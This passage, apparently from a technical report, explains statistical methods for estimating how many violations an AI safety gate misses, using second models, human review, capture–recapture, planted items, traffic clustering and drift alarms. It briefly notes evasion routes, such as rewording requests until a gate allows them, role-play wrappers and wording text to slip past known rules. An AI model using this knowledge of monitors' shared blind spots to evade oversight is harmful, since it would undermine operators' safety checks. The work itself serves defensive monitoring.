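Reviewing the 110 items that both models flagged lowers the recall estimate from 88% to 84%, about halfway to the true value. Correcting the rest of the error takes nearly 10,000 more labels, and even then reviewers usually won't find any of the violating items that both models allowed.

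### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine a large number of model labels with a small number of human ones. Reviewers label a random sample, and the second model labels both the sample and the rest of the traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a refined version called PPI++, which in words is

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in all traffic − model's rate in the sample)

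If the sample contains an unusually high share of flagged items, it probably also contains too many misses, so the formula lowers the estimate. The number λ controls the size of this adjustment. When λ is zero, the model has no effect on the estimate, and when λ is one, the formula applies the full difference.

In the running example, suppose reviewers label 10,000 random allowed items. The human labels alone give a standard error of 141 misses. Adding the second model with the 1% false-positive rate and λ set to one would raise it to about 990, because nearly all the variation in the flags comes from false positives. The best value of λ is about 0.02, which lowers the standard error only to about 140. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the best λ would lower the standard error to about 87.

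Using the flags to choose which items people review is more effective for rare violations. If reviewers label 3,000 of the flagged items and 7,000 of the others, the standard error is about 43, even with the 1% false-positive rate.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the calibration items differ from the traffic. Suppose people mark 50% of the calibration items as violating and the second model flags 48%. With λ set to one, prediction-powered inference adds the difference of two percentage points to the 1.02% of live items that the model flags, which gives an estimate of about 30,000 misses. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 200 because it uses separate measurements of r and f, neither of which depends on how many items are violating.

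The estimate assumes that r and f are the same in the calibration set and in live traffic. If the permitted items in the calibration set are easier than those in live traffic, the true false-positive rate will be higher than the measured one, and an error of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to ruin the estimate. Pinterest therefore measures its model's error rates on a random part of the same daily sample. With such a sample, the objection to prediction-powered inference is also much weaker.

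### A second look at 84 disagreements

This section has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference reviewers' mistakes can make. Their leaderboard, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks AI models by how well they resist jailbreaks. An automated evaluator decides whether each response gives real help with a harmful request, and the researchers checked its decisions against human labels on 600 responses.

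At first, the evaluator appeared to have missed 74 of 260 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 of 340 harmless ones. People then relabeled those 84 responses, seeing only the request and the response. They agreed with the evaluator on 16 of the 74 apparent misses and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms. This lowered the evaluator's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

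The results for individual models suggest that label errors matter most when harmful responses are rare:

| Model that wrote the responses | Labelled harmful at first | Apparent misses | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 163 of 228 | 40 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 of 172 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 100 | 5 | 5 |

For GPT-5.5, the evaluator seemed to have missed all five harmful responses, but the second review found that none of them was harmful. Five is a small number, but this pattern is expected because reviewers also flag some responses wrongly, and wrong flags make up a larger share of the total when there are few real violations.

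In the running example, violations are far rarer than in any of these samples. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.1% of permitted items as violating, a random sample of 10,000 allowed items would contain about 10 false misses along with the two real ones, raising the estimate from 200 to about 1,200. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

Timm and colleagues did not re-review the other 516 responses, on which the evaluator and the first reviewer agreed, so they looked only for mistakes whose correction would improve the evaluator's score. Any reversal among those 516 would have counted against the evaluator, as a miss if both had wrongly called the response harmless or as a false alarm if both had wrongly called it harmful.

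If 17 (about 5%) of the 330 responses that both had called harmless were actually harmful, the miss rate would return to 28.5%, cancelling the improvement. A second person independently labelled a fifth of the 600 responses, and the reported agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which adjusts for agreement by chance) implies that the two people differed on roughly one response in ten. Labels that matched the evaluator's verdict are probably more reliable than average, so there may be fewer than 17 errors, but zero seems unlikely.

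The true miss rate is therefore probably somewhat above 23.6%. Relabelling a random 100 of the 516 agreements, and counting each reversal as about five, would have given an estimate of the difference. Mixing those 100 in with the disagreements would also have kept reviewers from guessing that every response they saw was in dispute.

### Models that apply the wrong criterion

Some of a second model's wrong flags are not random slips. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models apply the rule they are given or react to whatever seems harmful. They asked four models to judge the same texts separately by three criteria:

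- **Appearance:** does the text contain seriously offensive wording?
- **Intention:** does the author support or encourage harm?
- **Demonstration:** does the text itself contain usable instructions or details that someone could imitate?

A question about how to kill a person and escape punishment shows harmful intent but provides no instructions, so it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule. Llama-3.1-70B flagged it under both. It also used the demonstration rule to flag a question about which piracy websites to avoid.

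When the intention and demonstration rules required different answers for a text, the four models got both answers right only 6% to 17% of the time on a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Tossing a coin for each rule would get both right 25% of the time. On the other three datasets, the models got both right 22% to 53% of the time.

Most of these texts had no human labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive wording and procedural detail, and fixed formulas turned the scores into a label for each rule. On 200 texts that people also labelled, their majority label matched the formulas' label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be labelling errors. The four models are also no longer the newest, and current ones may follow criteria better.

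Under the appearance rule, the models wrongly flagged many texts that contained only mild, joking or quoted bad language. But on a dataset of news-site comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 25% of the texts that broke the intention rule, and GPT-5.2 caught 33%. A second model may therefore add wrong flags under one part of a policy and fail to catch the first model's misses under another.

Giving the second model the gate's narrow policy may therefore not stop it from flagging content that only a broader policy would forbid. Running it again, or taking a majority vote of several similar models, probably won't help if they all share this tendency. An operator can check for the problem in advance by testing the second model on items that break one of its rules but not another. The operator should also measure the false-positive rate separately for each rule, since an average could hide one rule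 that produces most of the wrong flags.

### When reviewers disagree

People found these criteria difficult too. Five annotators with backgrounds in language research labelled the 200 texts as safe, unsafe or uncertain. On average, two of them agreed on 70% of the texts for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration. The researchers had deliberately included many hard cases, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher. In the Bluesky study, two researchers agreed on 91% of posts.

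A shadow comparison also selects hard cases, because the two models are most likely to disagree about items near the policy's boundary. At Pinterest, experts who check the labelling model's false positives typically find borderline material rather than plainly harmless content. Reviewers therefore spend much of their time on the items they label least reliably.

Lee and colleagues' method assumes that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving their differences. A majority vote of three reviewers is one such procedure, but it gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. It is better to keep the individual votes so the operator can see how much of the estimate depends on split votes.

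The FDA suggests a way to report unclear test results, which is to calculate the result once with all of them counted as positive and once with all of them counted as negative. The same method would work here. Suppose three reviewers read the 10,173 flagged items, agree that 150 are violating, and disagree on another 200. If we count only flagged items, the gate has missed between 150 and 350 violating items, and its recall is between 70% and 84%.

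Adding reviewers may not narrow that range, because they may disagree about what the policy means. In that case, someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether it covers the disputed items. Pinterest's experts do this for widely viewed items that its model keeps flagging. Some turn out to be labelling errors, and others lead the company to clarify the policy and rewrite the model's instructions.

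## What if both models miss the same items?

In the four-cell example, both models allowed 996,500 items, which included 50 of the gate's 200 misses. Reviewers could read thousands of these items without finding a miss.

An operator would therefore like to estimate the shared misses from the other three cells. The simple formulas for this assume that the two models make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes.

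### Why mistakes coincide

The second model in the example misses 7% of all violating items. If its mistakes were independent of the gate's, it would also miss 7% of the gate's 200 misses, or 14 items, but it misses 50.

One reason both models may miss the same items is that some items are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Programmers worked independently from the same specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

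Fiction seems to be one of the hard cases for safety classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, reports that the classifier's main genuine misses were jailbreaks and harmful requests wrapped in elaborate role-play. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same weakness in tests by Kramár and colleagues.

Developers can also train two models in ways that make them miss the same items. If the people who labelled a training set didn't recognise a slang term for a drug, every model trained on those labels may learn that the term is harmless. A gate trained on the second model's verdicts will copy many of that model's misses. Two models built from the same base model share most of their training.

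Users can increase the overlap by rewording a request until the gate allows it, because a similar second model may well allow the same wording.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. An operator can apply the same reasoning to violating items, using the gate's correct blocks as the first catch and the second model's correct flags as the second. The formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

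total violating items = gate's catches × second model's catches ÷ items caught by both

Suppose a second model catches 95% of violating items, both among those the gate caught and among those it missed. It catches 950 of the 1,000, including 760 of the gate's 800. The formula gives 800 × 950 ÷ 760 = 1,000, so the gate missed 200. Together the two models found 990 items, and the estimate correctly includes the 10 that both missed.

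Now suppose 100 of the gate's 200 misses use a code that neither model understands. The second model catches 95% of the other 900 violating items, which is 855, and the overlap is still 760. The formula gives 800 × 855 ÷ 760 = 900, so the operator would estimate 100 misses when there are 200. The operator couldn't detect this error from the counts, because two independent models would produce the same counts if there were only 900 violating items.

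The size of the error follows from a simple ratio:

estimated misses ÷ true misses = second model's recall on the gate's misses ÷ its recall on the gate's catches

With the coded items, the second model's recall is 47.5% on items the gate missed and 95% on items it caught, so the estimate is half the true number of misses. In the four-cell example, the recalls are 75% and 97.5%, and the estimate is 154 misses instead of 200. The formula gives too few misses whenever the second model does worse on the items the gate missed than on the items it caught, which statisticians call positive dependence. It gives too many when the second model does better on the items the gate missed, which is negative dependence. This could happen if the gate were good at spotting scams and bad at spotting threats, and the second model were the reverse.

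Epidemiologists, who use the formula to estimate how many cases their registers missed, usually worry about positive dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes it as strongly suspected between hospital records and other registers, because the doctors who code a diagnosis in the hospital records are often also responsible for reporting it to the other register. The review recommends using at least three sources, since dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone.

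The formula also requires counts of confirmed violations. Using raw flags in the four-cell example would give 1,500 × 3,100 ÷ 1,100, or about 4,200 violating items instead of 1,000. In a simulation from *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), an estimate that ignored false diagnoses averaged 697 cases when there were actually 500.

Capture–recapture can work well if the two sources fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count the actions of AI agents when every log was incomplete. The test system had two kinds of telemetry log and a record of what the agents had changed by the end. The telemetry logs lost records when Theodoro shut down the programs relaying them. Comparing the telemetry with the final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs,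 after Theodoro excluded another 23 because of problems with their data. Comparing only the two telemetry logs gave an interval that contained the true count in 10 runs.

A third source doesn't always help. In simulations with three logs, Theodoro made records of actions not visible in the final state a fifth more likely to go missing. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before.

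### Latent-class models

Capture–recapture still requires people to check the flags. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate two tests' error rates without knowing who is ill. Their method is a latent-class model, in which each person or item has a true status that nobody observes. The analyst finds the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree and disagree.

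Two models' verdicts divide a population into four cells. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, the two recalls and the two false-positive rates. Hui and Walter added a second population with a different prevalence. This gives six independent shares and six unknowns, which is enough to solve the equations.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to classifiers working on a stream of unlabelled items, and suggest using different regions or data centres as the populations. If θ is the prevalence in one region, r₁ and r₂ are the models' recalls, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates, the share of items that both models flag is

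θ × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − θ) × f₁ × f₂

Each of the other cells has a similar equation.

The method needs three assumptions, and a gate could easily violate all of them. One is that prevalence differs between the populations. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite in livestock, the researchers planned to compare slaughtered animals with live ones, but had to combine the groups because infection was about equally common in both.

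The models' error rates also have to be the same in both populations. If one region's violations are mostly blatant spam and another's are mostly veiled threats, the gate's recall will probably differ between the two regions.

Finally, the models must be conditionally independent. Once you know whether an item is violating, one model's verdict must not help you predict the other's. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* rejects this assumption for two antibody tests because they measure the same biological process, and adds terms to the statistical model for their shared errors. The assumption is similarly doubtful for two language models reading the same text. But the analyst needs more data or outside information to estimate the extra terms.

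When violations are rare, shared false alarms can distort estimates even more than shared misses. In the four-cell example, both models wrongly flagged the same 320 permitted items. Independent models with the same false-positive rates would have shared only one or two false alarms. A latent-class model that assumed independence would therefore count nearly all of the 320 as violating.

Slote and Lee write that a goodness-of-fit test can check for conditional independence. But with two models and two populations, there are as many unknowns as numbers to estimate them from, so the equations can fit the data perfectly even if conditional independence doesn't hold.

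The assumption that two models' misses are independent is easier to defend when the models work very differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses two detectors of AI-written text, one trained on labelled examples and the other based on how predictable the text is. It also counts any flagged page from before 2022 as a false positive, because such pages contain almost no AI-written text. Few operators can run a similar check, because few have live traffic that they know to be clean.

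### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often a pair of models chooses the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
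| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

This measure doesn't apply directly to a gate. A gate can only allow or block, so two models that are both wrong about an item always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for a gate is how often both models are wrong about the same item.

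Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. They found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, because answers that shared its mistakes counted as correct. The same would happen if an operator used the second model's verdicts as reference labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether models are right and wrong about the same questions more often than their accuracy would predict. For simple yes-or-no verdicts, their measure reduces to

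(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The measure is 0 if the models' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. Among the 1,000 violating items in the four-cell example, both models are right on 780 and both are wrong on 50, so they agree on 83%. Independent models with the same recalls would agree on 75.8%. The measure is therefore about 0.30, and even this was enough to make the capture–recapture estimate leave out 46 of the 200 misses.

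Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A more capable second model may therefore miss fewer items, but a larger share of those it misses may also get past a capable gate.

Adding more models may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. Kohli calculates that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. People may also have found some of the 51 pairs ambiguous,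 but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap in the models' mistakes.

A language model can repeat a classifier's confident mistakes even when the two work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive language models repeated the mistakes too. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a second model will be least useful for the misses that the gate scored near zero, which sampling by the gate's scores also tends to overlook.

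Safety content itself provides a little evidence. To check the labels in Safety-Flag, Hu asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to relabel 150 items. The two models agreed with each other slightly more (a kappa of 0.92) than either did with the labels (0.89 and 0.87). The models may share some mistakes, or both may be right about a few items with bad labels.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the study closest to a live gate. Yang tested systems that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. One system was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models. The last column below applies the capture–recapture formula to Yang's counts to estimate how many actions one language model missed; the true number was 59.

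| Pair | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Estimated misses (true number: 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 32 |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 60 |

Using a second language model for comparison gives an estimate that is barely half the true number, while using the rules gives one that is almost exactly right, even though the rules are less accurate. Yang also found that a blocklist of only 50 patterns caught a few actions that panels of three language models had missed, although it missed 86% of the actions on its own.

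The result for the rules may be optimistic, because their developers had tuned them on some of these actions. On another collection, where every system missed most of the actions, the overlap between the rules' misses and the language models' was about halfway between what independent misses would produce and complete overlap. Someone who knew the rules could also word text to evade them. Still, an operator choosing a second model should consider how it works as well as how accurate it is.

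### Reading what both models allowed

Any kind of violation can turn up in a random sample of the items that both models allowed, but the sample has to be very large. In the four-cell example, only about one in 20,000 of these items is a miss.

A random sample also provides the independence that capture–recapture requires, because chance alone determines which items are in the sample. In the 2022 simulation, estimates from a random sample of 100 people had a standard deviation of 148 cases. Combining the sample with the error-prone case reports reduced that to 104, and the average estimate was very close to the correct 500. The benefit shrank as more of the reports were wrong, so it would probably be small for a second model whose flags are mostly false alarms.

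Reviewers also miss some harmful items. They may not know the latest slang for a drug or be able to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a routine one, so specialists should review some of the sample.

Using a language model to label the sample is much cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the other two models. Dobi and colleagues give a related warning about Pinterest's labelling model. If it makes more mistakes on content with high risk scores or many views, its error rates on a convenient test set will be wrong for the live sample, and so will any Rogan–Gladen correction that uses them.

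### Planted test items

An operator can also send items it knows are violating through the live system and check whether the system catches them. The operator should mark these items in its own records so they don't count towards prevalence, hide the mark from both models and any reviewers, and make sure nobody outside the test receives the post or the chatbot's reply.

Planted items quickly reveal a gate that has stopped working. Sending one planted item a day through each source of traffic would have exposed the eleven-month gap that The Next Web reported at Anthropic, provided those sources included the contractors' platforms.

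Planted items can also show how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose the operator plants 500 items, the gate allows 100 of them, and the second model flags 75 of those 100. The second model's recall on the gate's misses is 75%. In the four-cell example, reviewers found 150 misses among the items that only the second model flagged. Dividing 150 by 0.75 gives 200, the correct total for the gate's misses.

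Planting items works only if they are as hard for the second model as the live misses are. If a fifth of live misses use a code that the operator has never heard of, none of the planted items will use it, and the estimate will again be too low. Items from public datasets are a poor choice because either model may have trained on them. New items written by specialists, or reworded versions of misses that other checks have found, are better.

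### Reports and outside testers

User reports and tips can reveal a kind of violation that nobody at the company had thought to look for. A person who receives a scam can recognise it from what happens next, and neither model has that information.

Companies can also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers several versions of its classifiers before releasing models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found vulnerabilities, which helped Anthropic strengthen the classifiers.

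An operator should run the item from every confirmed report through the second model. If that model also allows the item, both models have missed it, and the operator can search for similar items. But reports rarely reveal harms that everyone involved wants to keep quiet, and testers look for attacks that work, so their success rate is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary traffic.

### Clustering the traffic

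Another approach is to group similar conversations and look for groups that the gate should block more often. *Clio* describes how Anthropic did this in 2024. A Claude model summarised each conversation, software grouped the summaries by meaning, and a model gave each group a title. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, it then compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high ratings but few flags were possible misses, and through these groups Anthropic found the unflagged translations of sexually explicit text.

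Grouping helps because one unflagged translation could be a fluke, while a group of them suggests that the classifiers don't handle translation properly. It can also reveal abuse that no single conversation would show. For example, Anthropic found a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam. None of the individual conversations broke its policy, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have been right to allow them all.

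Clio isn't fully independent of the models it checks. Anthropic treated Sonnet's ratings as the correct answers, so if Sonnet and the classifiers had both failed to recognise a kind of harm, the group of conversations containing it would have had a low rating and few flags, just like a harmless group. Someone reading the group's title might still have noticed the problem. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, but the test didn't measure how well it detects harm.

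The paper also says that Clio can't identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that something isn't happening. In the four-cell example, the 50 shared misses might form a visible group if they all came from one spam campaign, but 50 unrelated requests would be scattered among thousands of harmless groups.

The self-assessment that Anthropic introduced in 2026 fills part of this gap, because Claude assesses every conversation separately and can flag a violation that happens only once. But the nightly grouping that follows includes only what Claude has flagged. Clio grouped conversations whether or not a model had flagged them, so people could notice kinds of violation that the models didn't recognise.

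## How does the comparison become a continuing benchmark?

A single shadow comparison estimates what a gate missed in one period. If the operator repeats it every week and measures the same way each time, it can also show whether the gate is getting worse.

### What has to stay the same

The number of misses an operator finds depends on the policy text, the second model, the rule for choosing items to review and the reviewers' instructions. Changing any of these can change the number even if the gate stays the same.

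If the second model reads the policy text as instructions, the text both defines violations and affects how the model labels content. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system built on past decisions, notes that minor changes in wording can alter a language model's verdict on the same content. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two prompts for labelling the same adult-content items. One prompt caught 23.8 percentage points more of the violating items than the other, but it also wrongly flagged 17 points more of the permitted ones. If the prompt changed between measurements, a difference that large would hide any real trend.

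A rented second model can change without the operator doing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that only five documented a way to request a fixed version. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. Even a fixed version may start to behave differently, because the company can change the filters or hidden instructions around it, and none of the nine gave customers a way to check. An operator can avoid this problem by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

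When the second model has to change, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks. If the old one flags 2,000 allowed items per million and the new one flags 2,600, the extra 600 per million come from the switch. *ROSE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to grade computer-written database queries, attaches the model's name and release month to every score. Old scores keep their original label, and a new model replaces the old one only if it does better on four measures on a validation set.

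Weighting protects the estimate from some changes in sampling. When Pinterest updates the risk scores it uses to choose items, Dobi and colleagues calculate the estimate with both old and new scores and check that the results agree within the margin of error. Weighting doesn't correct for changes in reviewers' instructions. In the earlier example, where reviewers disagreed about 200 flagged items, telling them to count doubtful cases as violations would raise the number of misses from 150 to 350.

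### Re-running a frozen set of items

An operator can detect these changes by keeping a fixed set of past items and rerunning both models on them after changing a model, a threshold, the policy or the instructions. The operator should also rerun the models on a schedule, in case a supplier has changed something without saying so. Each saved item has to include everything the gate received, such as the earlier messages in a conversation.

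*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple measure of change between versions t and t+1:

D = the probability that version t and version t+1 give different verdicts on the same item

If 30 of 1,000 frozen items get a different verdict, D is 3%. This doesn't show whether the new version is better, so someone has to read the 30 items. Counting the two directions separately also helps, because a change from block to allow matters more here than the reverse. Some language models answer the same question differently from run to run, so the operator should first run the same version twice to see how large D is when the version hasn't changed.

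The frozen set needs to be large. If no verdict changes among 1,000 randomly chosen items, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million, by the rule of three. With 100,000 items, that limit falls to 30 per million. Rerunning the models on that many items requires no human labels, but the operator should add a smaller set of labelled violations, because a random sample contains few violations.

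Pinterest keeps a set of items labelled by policy specialists, which Tian and colleagues call a golden set. Every label refers to a particular version of the policy, and Pinterest never edits a version of the set after publishing it. The company uses the set to check its labelling model in two ways. It reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where any large change in quality points to a technical fault. It also tests the model on the newest items, where a drop in quality suggests that the content has changed.

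Pinterest can use the golden set to compare versions but not to measure the live miss rate, because the set contains roughly equal numbers of violating and permitted items, and Pinterest chooses new items partly because they are unlike those already in it.

### Why disagreement rises

If the number of items that the gate allows but the second model flags rises from 2,000 to 3,000 per million, the frozen set narrows down the cause.

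| Cause | Gate's verdicts on frozen items | Second model's verdicts on frozen items | Correct labels for frozen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse gate | Some blocks become allows | Same | Same |
| Changed second model | Same | More flags | Same |
| Changed policy | Same until someone updates the gate | Same until someone updates the model | Some change |
| Different traffic | Same | Same | Same |

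Since several causes can act at once, the operator can run the old versions on this week's traffic to see how much each contributes. If the old gate and the current second model produce 2,100 disagreements, the new gate accounts for about 900 of the extra 1,000. This works only if the operator has kept a runnable copy of the old gate.

If the models and the policy haven't changed, the traffic probably has, and the number of correct blocks helps show how. If users are sending twice as many violations of the usual kinds, correct blocks and misses should both double, from 800 to 1,600 and from 200 to 400 in the running example. If misses double while correct blocks stay at 800, users have probably found something the gate doesn't recognise. The gate will still give the same verdicts on the frozen items, but its recall on current traffic has fallen from 80% to 67%, and it needs retraining.

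Reviewers' labeling can drift too. Mixing some frozen items into their normal work, without telling them which, shows whether they still give the same labels under the same policy.

### When the line itself moves

In August 2026, Anthropic updated both Fable 5's biology classifier and the rules behind it. At launch, the classifier blocked clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually pass, but the classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

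A second model that still followed the launch rules would flag most of the newly allowed questions, and the classifier would seem to have become much worse. In an invented example, the launch classifier blocked 1,000 biology questions, and the new classifier blocks 150 of them and allows the other 850.

| | Judged by the launch rules | Judged by the August rules |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that should be blocked | 1,000 | 140 |
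| New classifier's misses | 850 | 10 |
| New classifier's wrong blocks | 0 | 20 |
| Launch classifier's wrong blocks | 0 | 860 |

A graph that joined July's figure under the launch rules to August's under the new rules would show no wrong blocks for the launch classifier and ten misses for the new one. The new classifier would look slightly worse, even though it removed 840 wrong blocks and introduced only those ten misses. The operator should judge both classifiers by the August rules.

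Whoever runs the benchmark also has to decide which document is the standard. Even at launch, Anthropic described the harmless questions being blocked as false positives. If the standard is the harm Anthropic wants to prevent, the policy barely changed and the classifier now matches it more closely, but if it is the classifier's written rules, the policy changed a great deal. Either standard can work, but the reviewers and the second model have to use the same one.

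When a policy changes, Pinterest has specialists relabel its golden set under the new policy. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items' labels change under the new policy before anyone changes a model. Dobi and colleagues also periodically relabel past samples so that old and new estimates use the same definition.

### A weekly alarm

The number of confirmed misses varies by chance even if the true miss rate stays the same. Suppose reviewers label equally large random samples each week and confirm 10 misses on average. If the misses are unrelated to one another, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. An alarm set at 19 or more misses would go off falsely in about 0.7% of weeks, or once in 139 weeks on average. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 62% of weeks.

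A lower threshold catches more but also causes more false alarms. Labelling more items improves both.

| Usual misses found per week | Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Weeks in which a doubling sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% |
| 10 | 19 or more | 0.7% | 62% |
| 20 | 32 or more | 0.8% | 91% |

These figures are too optimistic if misses come in bursts, such as when one customer sends hundreds of similar requests. This is another reason to count accounts as well as misses.

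### Adding up small rises

The alarm at 19 often misses smaller changes. If the average rises from 10 to 15, the alarm goes off in only 18% of weeks. Counts of 14, 15, 13 and 17 would not trigger it, although four such weeks in a row are unlikely if the average is still 10.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's misses − 12)

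The 12 lies between the usual 10 and the 15 the operator wants to detect, so the total tends to stay near zero in normal times and climb by about three a week after a rise to 15. Suppose the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. The counts above give totals of 2, 5, 6 and 11, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week.

| True average per week | Average wait with the alarm at 19 | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
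|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 139 weeks | about 160 weeks |
| 15 | 5.5 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 20 | 1.6 weeks | about 1.8 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects the smaller rise sooner and gives slightly fewer false alarms, but it takes slightly longer to detect a doubling. An operator can use both, though they would then get the false alarms from each.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Repeated checking makes false alarms almost inevitable in the long run. If each weekly check has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval every day would make false alarms much more likely.

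*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that avoids this. Before launch, the operator uses labelled items to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's normal error rate. After launch, the operator labels items as they arrive and keeps updating a lower limit on the average error rate so far. The test raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

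The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals made wide enough that they should all contain the true value. If the operator chooses a 5% risk, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

With these wider intervals, the test needs more data to detect a change. It also averages everything since launch, so it is slow to detect a late change. If reviewers confirm 10 misses a week for a year and then 20 a week for ten weeks, the average rises only to 11.6. The operator can restart the test every few months to avoid this, but each restart adds a new risk of a false alarm.

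### How small a change Pinterest can detect

Pinterest compares the average of its daily estimates over one week with the average over another. Dobi and colleagues give the smallest relative change this can reliably detect as

minimum detectable effect ≈ 0.76 × h ÷ θ

θ is the usual share of views that go to violating content, and h is the half-width of one day's 95% confidence interval. The 0.76 is (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 7). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The square root comes from comparing two seven-day averages.

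| Policy area | Labels per day | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the smallest detectable change and uses the fewest labels, probably because its violations are more common or its risk scores are better at finding them. A 5% detectable change implies a daily margin of about 6.5%, which would require roughly 900 violating items a day if every item had the same weight.

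Few gates could match this when measuring their misses. With 10,000 random labels a day, the running example's false omission rate of 0.02% would have to roughly double for the change to be detectable under the formula. With 100,000 labels a day, it would have to rise by about a third.

The formula also assumes that one day's error is unrelated to the next day's. If the errors are correlated, the variance of a weekly average increases by a factor of

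1 + 2 × the sum, for ℓ from 1 to 6, of (1 − ℓ ÷ 7) × ρ(ℓ)

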